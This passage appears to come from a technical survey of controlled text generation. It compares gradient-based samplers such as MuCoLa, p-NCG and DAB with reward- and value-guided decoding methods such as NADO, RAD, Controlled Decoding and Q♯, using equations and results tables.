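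For a cell to receive the right total probability, the density inside it has to be the token's probability divided by the cell's volume, weighted by a bell curve. Computing these volumes exactly for GPT-2 is intractable, and approximate methods barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, while GPT-2's embeddings have around 1,000. Amini and colleagues therefore treated all volumes as equal, and acknowledged that this might not hold. Under this assumption, if two tokens are equally probable but one has a cell with twice the volume, the sampler picks that one twice as often. All three researchers also worked on *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, which lists their earlier method among the failures.

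### Five tokens on a ring

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* measures the errors on a toy language with two tokens, −1 and +1. A text has five tokens in a ring, so the last one is next to the first, and its energy is

$$E(x) = -0.42\,(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1)$$

Each pair of equal neighbours raises a text's probability, and each unequal pair lowers it. There are only 32 texts, so the true distribution takes a few lines to compute. The two texts with all tokens alike have weight $e^{2.1} = 8.17$ each. Twenty texts have two unequal pairs and weight $e^{0.42} = 1.52$ each, and ten have four unequal pairs and weight $e^{-1.26} = 0.28$ each. The weights add up to 49.6, so each text with all tokens alike has a probability of 0.165.

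MuCoLa's update is also simple enough to solve here. With step size $\alpha$, each token moves from $x_i$ to $x_i + 0.21\,\alpha\,(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1})$, plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The token then becomes +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. The last three columns of the table follow from this rule.

| Texts | Number | Target | MuCoLa, tiny steps | MuCoLa, $\alpha = 1.5$ | MuCoLa, $\alpha = 5$ |
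|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five alike | 2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One odd token | 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Two odd tokens, side by side | 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Two odd tokens, apart | 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| *Total variation distance* | | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The *total variation distance* is how much probability would have to move between texts to make two distributions match. The paper plots this distance against step size and finds that MuCoLa comes fairly close to the target for a certain range of step sizes but never reaches it.

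Two errors partly cancel in that range. With tiny steps, the noise only has to carry a token halfway to the other value before the projection moves it the rest of the way. The gradient acts over only half the distance and accounts for half the energy difference, so MuCoLa samples texts in proportion to the square root of their target probabilities. Larger steps strengthen the gradient relative to the noise, which makes the uniform texts more common. At $\alpha = 5$ their share is nearly right. But all tokens update at once from their neighbours' old values, so texts with two separate odd tokens remain more than twice as common as they should be.

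COLD ends up far from the target in the same test, and the ring shows that its distribution can depend on an arbitrary constant. Since $(-1)^2 = 1^2 = 1$, adding $k\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_5^2)$ to the energy changes no text's probability, but it does change the distribution over continuous vectors. With $k$ at 0.42 or below, no valid density exists. With $k$ just above 0.42, nearly all samples have five tokens of the same sign, and with a very large $k$ all 32 sign patterns are about equally likely.

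Structured Voronoi Sampling reaches the correct distribution on the ring because the two tokens are placed symmetrically, so their cells have equal volume. This does not hold for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Proposing only real tokens

Zhang, Liu and Liu had described the basis for a repair in 2022. An ordinary Langevin step amounts to drawing a point from a bell curve centred on the gradient step. Their *discrete Langevin proposal* evaluates that curve only at the allowed points and rescales the values to sum to one:

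$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla E(x)\cdot(x'-x) \;-\; \frac{\|x'-x\|^2}{2\alpha}\right)$$

The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much the energy would change. The second penalizes distant tokens, for which that estimate is unreliable. Both terms are sums over positions, so the program can compute one gradient and then draw new tokens for all positions in parallel.

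The factor of one half balances moves in opposite directions. If a move lowers the energy by $\Delta$ and the gradient estimates this change correctly in both directions, the move gets a factor of $e^{\Delta/2}$ and its reverse gets $e^{-\Delta/2}$. Their ratio is $e^{\Delta}$, as the target requires.

The Metropolis-Hastings rule corrects for errors in the estimate by rejecting some moves. In the sine example, the program still proposes both values equally often, but it rejects 98% of moves from 1 to −1. The correction requires computing a second gradient, at the proposed text.

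Zhang and colleagues also considered skipping the correction to save time, and proved that for quadratic energies, such as the ring's, the resulting error vanishes as the step size shrinks. But *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* proves that the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. On the ring with $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance term for changing one token is $4/0.2 = 20$, so ignoring the gradient, the program would propose that change about once in 500 million tries.

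The 2023 paper adapts the proposal to GPT-2 under the name *p-NCG*. With the squared distance, a few embedding coordinates with large deviations dominated the formula, and the sampler rejected most moves. A different distance measure fixed this. A second sampler, *Gibbs with Langevin*, changes one position at a time and never proposes the token already there. It suits the later stages of a run, when p-NCG changes at most one token per step and proposes no change about 15% of the time. A hybrid therefore starts with p-NCG and switches to Gibbs with Langevin once the sentence is mostly formed.

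When the researchers sampled from plain GPT-2, the average energy under both new samplers settled at the level of GPT-2's own texts. MuCoLa's average energy fell at first but then stayed at the wrong level.

### Whether correct samplers control text better

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* acknowledges that sampling from the wrong distribution could still produce better text, because the older methods might have useful properties that their theory doesn't explain. The researchers tested this with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on restaurant descriptions. Each method generated 20 texts of 20 tokens for each of seven kinds of food, such as Italian or fast food. The researchers checked the results with a separate classifier from the one used in the energy function.

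| Method | Requested food (%) | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 12 | 5.1 | 0.67 |
| FUDGE | 30 | 5.6 | 0.65 |
| MuCoLa | 58 | 33.1 | 0.51 |
| Langevin on Voronoi cells | 91 | 14.3 | 0.51 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92 | 13.9 | 0.49 |
| p-NCG | 96 | 6.8 | 0.78 |
| p-NCG, then Gibbs with Langevin | 99 | 5.2 | 0.68 |

The correct samplers controlled the text best, and the hybrid's text was about as fluent and varied as plain GPT-2's. But the methods did not all sample from the same target, because the researchers tuned the classifier's weight separately for each one. They used 2.0 for MuCoLa, 1.5 for the Voronoi methods and 1.25 for the new samplers. A lower weight leaves more room for fluency, so part of the improvement in perplexity may come from the change in target rather than from more accurate sampling. The higher success rate is more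 impressive, though, because a lower weight pushes the text less strongly toward the desired attribute.

Another comparison in the table weakens the case for exact sampling. "Langevin on Voronoi cells" uses the same cells as Structured Voronoi Sampling but does not account for the energy jumps at the borders and accepts every move. It did equally well, scoring 91% against 92%. Amini and colleagues found the same in a test on positive sentiment, where it scored 82% and Structured Voronoi Sampling 84%, with widely overlapping margins of error. MuCoLa scored 66% and plain GPT-2 55%. Handling the borders properly distinguishes their method in theory, but it made no measurable difference to control. A cleaner test would run p-NCG with and without its acceptance step on the same energy.

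Best-of-N sampling is much simpler and would probably also work for the food task. Plain GPT-2 wrote about the requested food 12% of the time. If that rate were the same for every kind of food, 99% of batches of 36 drafts would include at least one suitable text to select. The correct samplers would be more valuable for rarer attributes, which the paper did not test.

### BOLT: tuning the logits

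Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, gave up moving whole texts by gradients. Such methods need many steps to produce readable text, because they adjust all positions together and only the energy makes neighbouring words fit. BOLT lets the base model write each draft in the ordinary way and tunes a correction to its logits $\ell_t$:

$$\ell'_t = \ell_t + \left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right) b_t$$

Here $b_t$ contains a *bias* for every token in the vocabulary at position $t$, and $L$ is the length of the text. The procedure has three steps:

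1. The base model writes a draft, always choosing the token with the highest corrected logit.
2. The program computes the draft's energy, which is minus the classifier's probability of the attribute plus a fluency term with a weight of 0.1.
3. It adjusts the biases along the gradient and has the model write again.

After at most eight rounds, the program returns the draft with the lowest energy. For toxicity, it stops early if the classifier's toxicity probability falls below 0.01. By comparison, the researchers allowed COLD up to 400 iterations.

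BOLT uses a *straight-through* estimate of the gradient. It writes the draft with real tokens but computes the gradient as if it had passed on the logits instead. The estimate is biased, but BOLT scores every draft as actual text.

The correction weakens toward the end of the text because changes to early tokens affect everything after them. In a test with 50-token texts, an external classifier found the requested sentiment in 79.7% of texts generated with this schedule. A correction that grew stronger toward the end reduced that figure to 72.0%, but also reduced perplexity from 7.4 to 4.8.

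The main sentiment test used PPLM's 15 prompts. For each prompt, every method generated 20 positive and 20 negative texts at each of three lengths, making 1,800 texts per method.

| Method | Steering classifier (%) | External classifier (%) | Perplexity | Tokens per second | Most fluent, human (%) | Right sentiment, human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61.5 | 55.1 | 9.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
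| MuCoLa | 93.2 | 86.6 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Mix and Match | 96.1 | 85.0 | 66.8 | 1.6 | 15.6 | 33.9 |
| BOLT | 95.8 | 80.1 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 74.4 | 56.7 |

The paper's headline claim, a sevenfold speed-up, compares BOLT with COLD, which did little better than guessing on sentiment. BOLT was 17 times faster than MuCoLa, which had the best external score.

Annotators compared 90 sets of three texts, one each from BOLT, MuCoLa and Mix and Match, and chose BOLT's as the most fluent 74.4% of the time. The test left out COLD, even though its perplexity was the closest to BOLT's. BOLT also penalized repeated words, which may explain some of its advantage over MuCoLa, whose texts included "a perfect, and very, very, very, very".

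BOLT's control was slightly worse than MuCoLa's according to both the external classifier and the annotators. Its score was also 16 points lower on the external classifier than on the steering classifier, compared with 7 points lower for MuCoLa. Both classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, so an independent measure might have shown a larger drop.

For toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. BOLT lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.404 for plain GPT-2 to 0.265, compared with 0.309 for MuCoLa and 0.340 for COLD. Perplexity nearly doubled, from 6.6 to 12.8, but was still lower than MuCoLa's 35.1 and COLD's 17.1. In a test of 100 sentences, annotators judged BOLT's the most fluent 51% of the time but saw almost no difference in toxicity, labelling 15.5% of BOLT's sentences toxic, 16.0% of MuCoLa's and 16.9% of COLD's.

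BOLT was no longer the most fluent method when a sentence had to contain several given words (4.5 on average). It included 99.2% of them, about as many as MuCoLa, but its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 25.9 for MuCoLa and 18.6 for COLD. Liu and colleagues explain that BOLT needed many more rounds, up to 100, to include all the words, and that the accumulated corrections disrupted the base model's text generation.

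### Bias tokens instead of bias vectors

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, found that BOLT's drafts changed less and less from one round to the next, while their perplexity got worse. Zhang had also introduced the discrete Langevin proposal, and the new method, DAB, uses it to choose a *bias token* for every position. A round of DAB goes like this:

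1. The base model writes a draft.
2. The program computes the gradient of the classifier's score at that draft. For each position it then draws a bias token, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests would raise the score. It considers only the base model's 250 most probable tokens.
3. The base model writes a new draft, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from the bias token's.

In the third step, the token at position $i$ is the $v$ that maximises

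$$\ell_i(v) - w_i\,r_i\,\|e(v) - e(b_i)\|^2$$

where $e(v)$ is the embedding of $v$ and $b_i$ the bias token. The factor $r_i$ scales the penalties to the same overall size as the logits, and $w_i$ sets the control strength. Suppose the draft is "The chicken was dry" and the bias token for the last position is "delicious". The base model could then choose "delicious" or a word with a similar embedding, such as "tasty", whichever fits better. The bias tokens need not form a sentence, because the base model always writes the text that the user sees.

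DAB runs 20 rounds for sentiment and toxicity and 200 for keywords, then returns the draft with the best score.

Pynadath and Zhang derive the procedure from a joint distribution over drafts $Y$ and bias sequences $B$:

$$P(Y, B) \propto p(Y \mid B)\,e^{f(B)}$$

DAB does not sample correctly from its target distribution either, because it always takes the highest-scoring token when writing, accepts every proposed bias token, and keeps only the best draft. This distribution also differs from the usual target because the score $f$ applies to the bias sequence instead of the text. A text that resembles high-scoring bias sequences is therefore likely even if it scores poorly itself. Choosing the best draft at the end compensates for this.

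The table gives the average probability of positive sentiment from two external classifiers, and results on 1,000 toxicity prompts. LM-Steer, a 2024 method, learns from labelled text how to transform the base model's word embeddings.

| Method | Positive, Yelp judge | Positive, SST-2 judge | Perplexity, sentiment | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.843 | 0.899 | 34.8 | 0.269 | 58.0 |
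| COLD | 0.515 | 0.670 | 15.9 | 0.266 | 38.9 |
| BOLT | 0.747 | 0.878 | 9.9 | 0.264 | 27.3 |
| LM-Steer | 0.900 | 0.948 | 72.2 | 0.265 | 52.7 |
| DAB | 0.894 | 0.975 | 11.8 | 0.211 | 25.6 |

DAB clearly improves on BOLT's control of sentiment with little loss of fluency. The paper's claim that DAB scores highest with every classifier is not quite right, since LM-Steer is ahead by 0.006 with the Yelp judge, though that is well within the margin of error. LM-Steer was trained on SST-2 and DAB's steering classifier on Yelp, so each method scored higher than the other with the judge trained on the other method's data. The two methods differ much more in perplexity.

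DAB had a lower average maximum toxicity than BOLT, but Perspective predicted the same share of continuations to be toxic for both, 6.8%. DAB seems to have made the worst continuations less toxic without reducing how often toxic ones occurred.

In the keyword tests, MuCoLa and COLD included a required word every time, but their texts had perplexities of 475 and 242. DAB included one 99.0% of the time with a perplexity of 23, and BOLT did so 99.1% of the time with a perplexity of 32. Pynadath and Zhang also measured how closely each text resembled sentences that GPT-4o had written with the same keywords. DAB and BOLT scored almost the same, at 0.830 and 0.829.

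DAB's reported speed is 23.2 tokens per second, against 9.5 for BOLT. DAB does save computation, because its gradient only has to pass back through the classifier, while BOLT's has to pass back through every step of writing. But the speeds count the tokens of every draft, and Pynadath and Zhang gave DAB about twice as many rounds so that both methods would take roughly the same time. At the settings behind these results, a user would wait about as long for a finished text from either.

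### One good text or the right mixture

BOLT and DAB work well for producing a single cheerful sentence, where it matters little whether the sentence came from the exact target distribution. Their results suggest that generating text with the base model preserves fluency better than updating vectors directly. The correct samplers might do equally well, but neither paper compares its method with p-NCG, which was tested only on restaurant descriptions.

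The distribution matters when a user needs many texts. A program that always returns the highest-scoring draft cannot meet a requirement on averages, such as having half of all biographies be about women. The distribution also matters when someone samples texts to estimate how often a steered model would produce something harmful.

On the ring, raising MuCoLa's step size from 1.5 to 5 increased the share of uniform texts from 22% to 31%, although the energy stayed the same. The step size therefore acts as a second, hidden control strength, and a developer who changes it to save time also changes the kind of text the sampler produces. With a correct sampler, the step size affects only how long the chain takes to reach the target, but the guarantee does not cover how long that is for a real language model. In the GPT-2 test, the average energy was at the right level, but the chain could still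 have missed whole groups of texts.

Like best-of-N, DAB tends to pick texts that its scorer overrates. Its texts averaged 0.992 on its own classifier but 0.894 on the external Yelp classifier. A correct sampler with moderate control strength also draws some overrated texts, but only as often as their base-model probability and score allow.

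## Reward models and value functions during decoding, from 2022

BOLT and DAB generate a text many times to get one good version. Steering in a single pass takes less compute, but it requires a score for every prefix of the text. FUDGE gets these scores from a classifier trained on prefixes. From 2022, researchers extended this idea to other kinds of scores, including those from reward models, which rate a chatbot's complete replies.

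An ordinary reward model is trained only on finished texts, so it scores a prefix as if the text ended there. It will probably give "To reset your password, open the" a low score, because that would be a useless reply, however good the continuation might have been. Nearly every candidate for the next word leaves the reply just as incomplete. A candidate that ends the sentence may score higher for that reason alone, which favours short replies. The score also ignores what the base model is likely to write next. For example, whether "Here is the proof" is a promising start or a bad sign depends on how good the base model is at mathematics.

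A *value function* predicts, from the prefix, the score that the finished text will get.

### The exact value of a prefix

The exact next-token rule multiplies each candidate's base probability by the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over the ways the base model might finish the text. The exact value function puts this average on the same scale as the reward:

$$V(x_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid x_{\le t}\right], \qquad p^*(v \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<t})\,e^{V(x_{<t},\,v)/\beta}$$

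Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive this result and credit it to earlier work. (In sequential Monte Carlo, estimates of the same average go by the name of twist functions.)

Several methods use the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$, in place of $V$. This would be correct if the program steered only the next token and let the base model write the rest. But the program also steers later tokens, which can lead to good continuations that the base model would rarely produce. The exact value accounts for this. When control is weak, it is close to the expected reward plus $\text{Var}(r)/(2\beta)$, a term that raises the value when outcomes are more uncertain. As control gets stronger, it approaches the highest reward that can still be reached.

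Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the two rules disagree. In it, the base model is equally likely to write token A or token B. Every text that continues from A scores 0.1, while one in 20 texts that continue from B scores 1 and the rest score 0.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Exact value, $\beta = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Exact value, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.70 |
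| Probability using expected reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability using exact value, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The exact value is higher for B than for A when $\beta$ is below about 0.73. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average score is 0.44 with the expected reward and almost 1 with the exact value. Lowering $\beta$ further to strengthen control makes the expected-reward rule worse, because it then always chooses A and scores 0.1.

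Zhou and colleagues also say that the expected-reward rule can end up further from the base model in this example. Their formula includes only the choice between A and B. Reaching the rare good ending after B adds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, so their claim holds only if A is less than a twentieth as likely as B.

### NADO: learning from the base model's own texts

For a hard constraint, the average in the exact rule is the probability that the finished text will pass. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a network called NADO to estimate this probability. The base model writes many texts, a checker labels each as a pass or a fail, and the network learns to predict the label from every prefix. The checker can be a few lines of code or a classifier, and nobody has to label additional text.

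Like FUDGE, NADO multiplies each candidate's base probability by a network's estimate, but it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. The network is usually smaller than the base model, so steering takes at most twice as long as ordinary generation.

The true probability of success at a prefix equals the average of the probabilities after each possible next token. Meng and colleagues penalise the network for breaking this rule. They prove that if every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the truth, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the actual one is below $(2L+2)\ln\delta$ for a text of $L$ tokens. If the estimates also follow the rule, the bound falls to $2\ln\delta$. For errors of up to 10% and a 20-token text, the bound is 0.19 nats instead of 4.0.

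Training fails when the base model almost never generates a passing text. In that case, a partly trained NADO steers the model as it generates training texts, and each text gets a weight that corrects for the steering.

One test used CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing several given concepts. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned with the concepts as input, included 87.0% of them, and NADO raised this to 97.1%. In a harder version, the base model never saw the concepts and included 8.5% by chance. With NADO it included 96.1%. Much of that gain came from a warm-up stage in which the network learned only from successful examples, which reached 79.7% on its own.

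Meng and colleagues also repeated FUDGE's experiment on translating informal Spanish into formal English. Unlike FUDGE's classifier, NADO was trained on the translation model's own outputs, 80,000 of them, and took the Spanish source as input. The average formality score was 0.45 for the plain model, 0.51 for FUDGE and 0.54 for NADO. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 17.0 to 18.0 with FUDGE and 20.8 with NADO.

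*BOOST* (2023) extends NADO from pass-or-fail labels to graded ones by predicting the expected score, and uses this version to make generated sentences agree better with common sense. *DiNADO* (2023) reports design flaws in the original NADO network and proposes a revised version.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding: a small model that reads left to right

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained their reward model on labelled human text instead. For toxicity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million online comments with human ratings between 0 and 1. For sentiment, they used millions of Amazon reviews and then SST-2. They gave every prefix the rating of the full text and weighted its error in proportion to its length, so in a 20-token comment the predictions at the last six tokens carry half the weight. The model therefore estimates the rating to expect if a person, rather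 than the base model, continued the prefix.

At each step, Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) takes the $k$ most probable tokens, computes a reward $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for the text with each token added, and samples from

$$\text{softmax}(z + \lambda\rho)$$

where $z$ contains the tokens' logits and $\lambda$ is the control strength, which Deng and Raffel call $\beta$. At a strength of 100, a lead of 0.05 in reward makes a token about 150 times as probable relative to another.

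The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can store its computations for the prefix and process only the new token. To generate 20 tokens with 20 candidates at each step, it processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies the computation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large and by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters. The second figure is low because the reward model is tiny by comparison. If it were as large as the base model, 20 candidates would multiply the computation by about 21.

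For toxicity, they used the same 10,000 prompts as Liu and colleagues and rescored the older methods' texts with Perspective in mid-2023.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text (%) | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 0.384 | 25.7 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| RAD, $k = 20$, strength 10 | 0.265 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 0.81 |
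| RAD, $k = 20$, strength 100 | 0.148 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| RAD, $k = 20$, strength 300 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| RAD, $k = 50$, strength 100 | 0.146 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.84 |

RAD clearly leads in reducing toxicity, although, like DExperts, it was trained on comments from Jigsaw. Its lead in fluency is doubtful. Liu and colleagues had reported perplexities of 25 for plain GPT-2 and 32 for DExperts. In RAD's comparison, plain GPT-2 has 11 but DExperts still has 32, so these two figures probably come from different set-ups. Perplexity also depends heavily on how many candidates the sampler allows. At a strength of 100, increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 50 raised perplexity from 13.7 to 19.0, a larger rise than from increasing the strength from 10 to 100 with 20 candidates.

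The same reward model worked less well on LLaMA. At a strength of 100, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.338 to 0.221 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.337 to 0.232 for the largest. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA's vocabulary splits words differently from GPT-2's, so the reward model receives unfamiliar fragments. They recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the reward model.

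RAD also did well in Liu and colleagues' sentiment test. With 50 candidates and a strength of 60, it made 63.6% of the continuations of negative prompts positive, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. It made 71.3% of the continuations of positive prompts negative, compared with 64.0% for DExperts. With only 20 candidates, RAD made 53.2% of the continuations of negative prompts positive.

These results are from RAD's strongest setting, where perplexity was 39. Whether RAD beats Quark, a method that fine-tunes the base model, depends on the setting. Quark made 46.6% of the texts positive with a perplexity of 14.5. At about the same perplexity, with 20 candidates and a strength of 20, RAD reached only 35.2%. Quark had an unfair advantage, though, because its training signal came from the same classifier that judged the texts.

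### Controlled Decoding: one token or one block at a time

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a *prefix scorer* to predict the expected reward. They tried two kinds of training:

- In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes complete replies, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix.
- In CD-Q, the scorer learns to make its estimate for a prefix equal its own average estimate over the next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only at the end of the text does it learn from the reward itself. The training texts can come from any source.

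The program can use the scorer in two ways. The first works token by token and multiplies each candidate's base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, which takes one pass of the scorer per token. The scorer was a fine-tuned copy of the base model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, so this roughly doubles the computation. The second works block by block. The program draws $K$ continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from it. This takes about as much computation as best-of-$K$ sampling, but the user sees the first block long before the reply is finished.

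Mudgal and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence from the base model, with one point for each setting of the control strength or $K$. In one experiment the reward was the length of the reply, which a program can measure without error, so the curve tests only the steering. The block method with CD-Q and $K = 6$ reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. That fits the upper bound on the divergence, which is 0.96 nats for each choice among six and 2.93 nats for a single choice among 50, so three blocks give about the same bound as best-of-50.

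Both versions of token-by-token control also did better on length than PPO, DPO and IPO, three training methods that change the base model's weights. PPO is ordinary reinforcement learning, and DPO and IPO learn from pairs of replies.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. The reward model had learned from human choices between pairs of replies, and a larger PaLM 2 judged the results. Token-by-token control helped little. The block method helped much more, especially with larger blocks, but did not match best-of-$K$. On summaries of Reddit posts, the block method beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-$K$.

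The prefix scorers' lower accuracy helps explain this. On unseen pairs of complete replies, the two prefix scorers matched the human choice about 63% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model, which best-of-$K$ uses. Guessing would give 50%. Differences between single tokens are also likely to be small compared with the scorer's errors, while 32-token blocks can differ by much more.

The scorer transferred to larger versions of PaLM 2 without retraining, and on these models the block method performed about as well as best-of-$K$. PPO, DPO and IPO would require training each new base model separately.

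### What a reward-against-KL curve adds

Almost any steering method can score higher if the user turns up the control strength, so a single accuracy figure partly reflects the setting the researchers chose. A curve shows how much reward a method achieves at each distance from the base model. If one method's curve lies entirely above another's, no setting lets the weaker method match the stronger one's reward at the same distance. The target distribution's own curve is the upper limit.

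Zhou and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems show that accuracy alone can give a very incomplete picture. The experiments compared steering by the expected reward, as in Controlled Decoding, with steering by the exact value. In both cases, a 1-billion-parameter model guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Base model and test | Plain (%) | Expected reward (%) | Exact value (%) | KL, expected reward | KL, exact value |
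|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary school students. On GSM8K the accuracies were almost the same, but the model steered with the expected reward diverged more than twice as much from its base. At higher control strengths, its divergence rose sharply and its accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

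The formulas suggest why. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so both rules rank tokens by the chance $s$ of a correct answer, but they use very different factors. At $\beta = 0.1$, these are:

| Chance of a correct answer | Factor from expected reward, $e^{s/\beta}$ | Factor from exact value, $1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 1,102 |
| 0.50 | 148 | 11,014 |
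| 1.00 | 22,026 | 22,026 |

The exact rule strongly penalises only tokens that leave almost no chance of success. It gives a token that guarantees success twice as much weight as one with an even chance, because later steering can still make the second succeed. The expected-reward rule gives it 149 times as much weight, and so overrides the base model where there is little to gain.

Zhou and colleagues' guide predicts the whole distribution of final rewards, so the user can change $\beta$ without retraining. To train it on prefixes like those it receives in use, they have the steered model start a solution and the base model finish it, then train the guide on the result. A second round of this raised accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems from 82.3% to 83.5%.

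Best-of-N was still more accurate than steering when there was enough computation to generate several solutions. When Zhou and colleagues used the same guide to choose among eight ordinary solutions by Llama 3, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.9%, compared with 78.4% from steering. Choosing among eight steered solutions gave 86.0%. With Llama 3.1 on MATH, choosing among eight solutions gave 54.0% with or without steering. Steering requires only the computation for one solution plus the guide's, but here it added almost nothing once the system could generate eight.

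### GenARM: a reward made of token scores

*GenARM* (2024) changes the form of the reward so that it applies to every prefix from the start. As *PARM* (2025) describes it, the reward model is itself a language model $\pi_\theta$, and a reply's reward is the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$r(x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that the better reply has the higher total. To generate text, the program uses each token's share of the total:

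$$q(v \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

One pass of $\pi_\theta$ scores the whole vocabulary, so a small reward model adds little computation. The rule resembles DExperts without an anti-expert.

A token's share of the reward is not its value, however. For this reward, the exact value of a candidate is its own log-probability plus a term for all the tokens that may follow:

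$$\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s>t}\log\pi_\theta(x_s \mid x_{<s})\Bigr)\right]$$

GenARM leaves out the second term. This does no harm if the term is about the same for every candidate, but it can lead to a bad choice when a high-scoring word leads to a poor ending. The labels apply only to complete replies, so they don't directly determine how the model should divide the total score among the tokens.

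GenARM handles several objectives by training a reward model for each and adding their log-probabilities with weights the user chooses. *PARM* instead trains a single reward model and adjusts its parameters to those weights, which avoids running several reward models at every token. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work on a unified reward model.

### Stepping in only when a reply turns unsafe

All the rules so far change the next-token probabilities even when the base model is already writing something acceptable. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose to leave such text alone. Their value $V$ is the probability that the base model's finished reply will be safe. At each step:

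1. The base model draws a token.
2. The program estimates $V$ for the text with that token added, and keeps the token if the estimate is at least a threshold $c$.
3. Otherwise it tries another draw. If $K$ draws all fail, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

A reply whose value never falls below the threshold comes out exactly as the base model would have written it. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, filtering never makes replies less safe on average. They also bound the share of safe replies that the filter changes unnecessarily. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, that share is at most

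$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$. Among replies that end safely, these odds do not rise on average, so the chance that they ever reach $m$ times their starting value is at most $1/m$. With $p = 0.84$, a threshold of 0.5 changes at most 19% of the safe replies, and a threshold of 0.2 changes at most 5%.

This guarantee can fail when the estimate is learned. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set $c$ using a separate collection of safe replies, so that the filter changes no more than a chosen share of safe replies on average. In their tests, the actual share stayed close to the chosen one.

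The researchers tested the filter on instruction-following models from Google, Mistral and Meta; the Mistral and Meta models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. A small network estimated $V$ from the base model's hidden states. At equal safety, the filter's replies stayed closer to the base model's than those of three other steering methods, and were about as helpful or more so. The table compares the share of harmless replies from the filter and Controlled Decoding on three collections of prompts. In the noisy version, the researchers added random errors to the estimates of $V$, with a standard deviation twice that of the estimates.

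| Prompts | Plain | Filter | Controlled Decoding | Filter, noisy | Controlled Decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 |

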